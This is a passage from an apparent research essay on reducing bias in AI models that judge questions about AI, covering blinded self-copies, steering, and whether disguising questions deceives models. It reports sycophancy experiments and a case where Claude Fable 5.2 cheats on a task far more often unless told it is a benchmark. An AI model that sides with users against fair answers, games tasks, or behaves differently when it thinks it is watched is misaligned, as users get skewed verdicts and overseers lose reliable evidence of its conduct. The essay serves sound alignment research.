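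The instructions look better on another measure, the models' preference for some groups over others. They mostly reduced it, although both models still favoured Black people. The redacted version left no detectable preference by race or gender. Its remaining error was partly a general shift, with GPT-4.1 more likely to say "yes" than when blinded and Qwen less likely.

In the hospital case, we want to know whether the verdict on the AI scheduler is too harsh or too lenient overall. A shift that affects every group equally would therefore be the main problem, although it is the lesser one in a study of discrimination. A judge that tried to ignore that the scheduler is an AI could end up treating the scheduler more leniently or more strictly than anyone else.

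### A copy that never saw the original

Like people, a language model cannot forget a fact on request, but it can consult a copy of itself that never learned the fact. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that let them send any prompt to a fresh copy of themselves and see its answer. The copy is blind to race and gender if the prompt leaves them out.

The models seldom used the tool well without help. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called its copy 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never did. GPT-4.1 never explicitly mentioned the person's race or gender in its calls under the "ignore" and "imagine" instructions, but 33% of its calls under "ignore" contained gendered pronouns. Sometimes a model sent the facts but left out the question, as if the copy could see the rest of the conversation. A model that disguised the hospital case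 for its own copy could easily make the same mistakes, for instance by calling the scheduler "it".

To find out what a model does with a good blinded answer, the researchers wrote the redacted prompts themselves and showed each model its copy's reply to them. Both models overwhelmingly deferred to that reply. Their final answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they were given any instruction alone, and showed no significant bias for or against any group.

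A second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes over matters such as shared flats and inheritances, and told each from both parties' points of view. Every prompt included both accounts, and only their order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. Moving the label "my side" from one party to the other shifted Qwen's support by 16.10 logits and GPT-4.1's by 9.34. When instructed not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 overcorrected and favoured the other party by 5.94 logits.

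For the blinded copy, the researchers replaced the two labels with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict in 79% of cases, and did so more often when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Qwen showed a similar gap (94% against 89%), but its reported overall rate of 85% is lower than both figures, so it is safer to rely on the gap than on the rates themselves. There was far less sycophancy than with instructions alone, but some remained.

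Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they overrode an unbiased answer they could see. That may be too strong, since a model whose own leaning decided close cases would produce the same gap, whether or not it recognised the leaning as bias. The models answered in a single word, so nobody can tell which overrides had a good reason.

### The hospital case with a blinded copy

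Christian and Mazor hid demographic details and the user's identity, so applying their method to questions about AI means extrapolating from a different problem. Both models are also old now. A more basic difference is that on the loans and promotions, the blinded answer is the fair one by assumption, so the informed model does best by deferring to it. In the hospital case, the blinded copy may lack a fact that matters, and an informed model that always deferred would leave that fact out of its answer too.

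The informed model therefore needs a rule for when to depart from the copy's verdict. One simple rule is that it may do so only if it names a fact about the AI system that the copy was not given and explains why that fact changes the answer.

1. The informed model reads the original question and lists the facts about AI systems that bear on it, with the direction in which each one points.
2. Fresh copies judge the version about the scheduling firm and give their reasons.
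3. The informed model reads the copies' verdict and either adopts it or names the listed fact that justifies a departure.
4. Somebody checks the fact and, where possible, tests how much it matters.

Suppose the copies give the firm's delay an average score of 60 out of 100, partly because the hospital could sue if anything went wrong. The informed model gives the AI system 40 and explains that a lawsuit is no deterrent to a piece of software. This is a proper ground for departure, because the firm in the disguised question really can be sued and the scheduler can't. To test it, the writer adds a sentence to the disguised question saying that nobody could recover damages from the firm, and asks new copies. If their average falls to 52, the fact accounts for 8 of the 20 points. The informed model must find a reason for the other 12 or give them up. (The scores are invented.)

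This arrangement eases the conflict between keeping the disguise faithful and making it hard to see through. The writer can leave the most revealing fact, the ability to resume with nothing lost, out of the version the copies see. The informed model can then start from the copies' verdict and add that fact back as a reason to be stricter.

Christian and Mazor point out that there is also a written record, so anyone can read the prompt sent to the copy and see whether the model overruled the copy's reply. This is stronger evidence than a model's account of its own reasoning, though it doesn't show why the model overruled the reply.

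#### Invented reasons

A model inclined to depart from the copies' verdict can look for a fact to justify doing so, and some of these facts will be false. It might say that the scheduler could be using the hour to copy itself elsewhere, which nothing in the case suggests. A check against the list of facts easily catches that. True facts that did not influence the verdict are harder to catch. The scheduler does run at 2,000 hospitals, but the copies had the same fact about the firm, so the number can't justify a different answer. A model may also present a principle as a fact, such as "AI systems must defer to their operators", even though that is the question it was asked to judge.

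The most awkward problem is selective effort, because a judge could accept every verdict it likes without comment and search hard for exceptions to the rest. Even if each exception were sound, the verdicts as a whole would be biased, much as GPT-4.1 deferred a little more often when its copy agreed with the user. The informed model should therefore write its list before it sees the copies' verdict, and include facts that favour the scheduler as well as facts that count against it.

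The test of adding a fact to the disguised question works for the lawsuit, which is an ordinary feature of a dispute with a firm, but it works badly for facts that the writer left out because they would reveal the subject. A person has to judge whether the informed model has given those facts reasonable weight.

The rule would do less for the other two questions. On the rights question, the most important difference is that nobody knows whether the system can feel anything, and an informed model could cite that uncertainty to justify almost any departure from its copy. On the risk question, nearly every relevant fact is about AI, so the informed model could always justify a departure. On all three questions, the informed model and its copies share any bias that doesn't depend on recognising AI, such as too much deference to orders in general, so that bias won't make them disagree.

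### Changing the model instead of the question

Someone with access to a model's internals could leave the question unchanged and alter how the model processes it. As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In a technique called steering, researchers find patterns in the activations that are associated with a particular idea, then strengthen or weaken them while the model answers. Migliarini and colleagues used steering to suppress their models' awareness of being tested.

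Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, steered something closer to the rights question. They worked with three small open models, two from Google's Gemma family and one of Meta's Llama models. From a set of about 3,100 prompts and replies, they took the average activations for replies that affirmed the model's consciousness and subtracted the average for replies that denied it. The difference, scaled to length one, is the "consciousness vector" v. At one layer of the network, they then replaced the activations x with

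x′ = x + c·v

where c sets the strength. They picked the layer and strength partly so that each model's ratings of its own consciousness would rise by 2 to 7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A rise in those ratings is therefore no discovery. The interesting results are the changes in what the models said about everything else.

| Rated for having a mind, from 0 to 10 | Unsteered models | Steered models | Average of 500 people |
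|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 7.04 | not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Other technology | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Natural things, such as the ocean | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |

The models' ratings of humans hardly changed, from 7.00 to 7.11, but their religious views did. Belief in God rose from 4.58 to 5.01 on a six-point scale, and answers about life after death went from −0.73, close to a firm "no", to +0.53, close to the human average of +0.61. Across 95 questions from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about their attitudes, the steered models' answers were closer to people's in all five areas tested, including moral values, hope and feelings about life. Scores on tests of general reasoning and of reasoning about what other people think did not change significantly.

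Kim and colleagues describe this as recovering human beliefs that safety training had suppressed. The survey answers support that description better than the ratings of minds do. Without steering, the models rated chatbots and other technology almost exactly as people did, and steering raised those ratings to more than four points above people's. The steered models rated everything at about 7, so they barely distinguished a chatbot from a human being, which is the distinction a judge of the rights question most needs to make.

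The experiment shows how hard it would be to remove bias from a judge, though it wasn't designed to remove any. Steering moves a model's attitude in one direction or the other, but to choose the value of c that would make the attitude fair, the developer would already need to know how readily a fair judge would credit an AI system with a mind. Adjusting a judge's view of AI minds would also alter its view of animals, so a disguised version of the rights question that used a parrot would no longer be an independent check.

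It is also unclear what the vector represents. Kim and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether the models' view of their own consciousness causes the other changes. When they instead removed the pattern that makes models refuse harmful requests, the same ratings rose by roughly half as much. A model's view of its own consciousness therefore seems to be linked to its safety training, which is a reason not to adjust it casually. All three models are small, and larger ones may behave differently. Steering also requires access to a model's weights, which most users of commercial systems don't have.

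### Is it honest to disguise a question?

All this assumes that it is acceptable to hide things from a judge whenever doing so improves the verdict. Some models object to pretence. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." The remark is weak evidence that the model minded, since training shapes what a model says about itself, but the case against deceiving models doesn't depend on their feelings.

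Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues for honesty on practical grounds. People may one day want to strike bargains with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs, for example by paying a system to reveal that it is misaligned, and the system would have to believe the offer. But developers control nearly everything it sees and already test models in made-up situations, so it could reasonably suspect another test and keep quiet. Each invented scenario, including a disguised question about a stop order, makes later sincere statements a little less credible.

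Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude that it cares about being honest with the model. It says it is still working out how to balance this against testing Claude's behaviour in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or impractical to stage for real. At the least, it hopes to help Claude "trust us when it counts". It also acknowledges that research on Claude raises questions about what sort of consent the model can give.

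How deceptive a disguise is depends on how it is written. "Party A runs scheduling for Organisation B" leaves something out but states nothing false. An invented dispute about a scheduling firm is no more of a lie than an exam question if the prompt offers it as hypothetical, but it is a lie if the prompt presents the firm as real. It would also be misleading to report a model's opinion on a parrot as agreement to anything about the deletion of AI systems.

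That makes the rights question the most delicate of the three. Redwood Research's list of situations in which people should avoid deceiving AI systems includes asking for a system's consent to how it is used and making promises to get its help with research on AI welfare. Claude's answer to a disguised question could hardly count as the feedback that Anthropic has promised to seek from it. The hospital case is less of a problem, as long as nobody is asking the judge what should happen to the judge itself.

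#### Telling the judge in advance

Medical researchers deal with a similar objection by asking permission. Participants in a placebo trial know that some of them will get an inactive pill, and they agree not to be told who. Developers could likewise tell a judge model that some of the disputes it will see have been rewritten to hide who is involved, and that it should judge each one as written. Redwood Research gives the same answer to this objection for several other uses of falsehood, such as traps that test whether a model will misbehave. If developers explain that some of what a model sees is false, without saying which parts, the model is uncertain but no longer deceived, and the developers keep most of the benefit.

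Even a notice that doesn't mention AI could undermine subject blinding by making the judge suspicious from the start. The judge would then be more likely to conclude from clues in the text that the question is about AI. Placebo trials mostly avoid this problem because a patient who suspects a placebo usually can't confirm it by studying the pill.

It could also change the judge's behaviour directly. In a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) described a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%, even though Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate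 went from 57% to 53%. The findings, which peralice calls very tentative, come from a couple of days' work on a single task, and that task was very different from judging a dispute.

The writer can limit both problems by giving the notice with every question, disguised or not. The judge then can't tell from the notice whether a particular question is disguised. Any effect on the judge's manner should also be much the same in the open and disguised versions, so comparing them is still fair. The verdicts may differ from those the judge would give without a notice, and the only way to find out is to run some questions with and without it.

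Another option besides a notice in the prompt is a set of rules that an AI company adopts and teaches to its models, as sketched in Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026). The company would reserve a pair of tags for statements its models can rely on, promise not to lie inside them, with narrow exceptions, and block outsiders from using them. A request for Claude's views on its own treatment could go inside the tags, and disguised disputes would stay outside. The company would use the tags rarely, so their absence would not suggest that a question was disguised.

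Forethought is much less sure about steering. If researchers insert a belief directly into a model's activations, the model may be unable to examine or doubt it the way it could doubt a sentence in a prompt. The draft tentatively proposes that researchers should by default induce only beliefs that they could permissibly have stated to a model that didn't know about the policy, though its authors say they are very confused about the issue. Anthropic includes steering among the practices whose effects on Claude's welfare it will try to consider. Steering would avoid telling the judge a made-up story, but it may interfere with the judge more than the story would.

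Blinded copies fare rather well here because the informed model knows the real question, why its copies are seeing another version and what will happen to their answers. It can object before anyone asks them. The copies that judge the firm still don't know the real question, but a model with the same weights has had the chance to refuse on their behalf. Redwood Research similarly recommends that developers who do deceive their models tell some copies about the practice and let them protest or negotiate.
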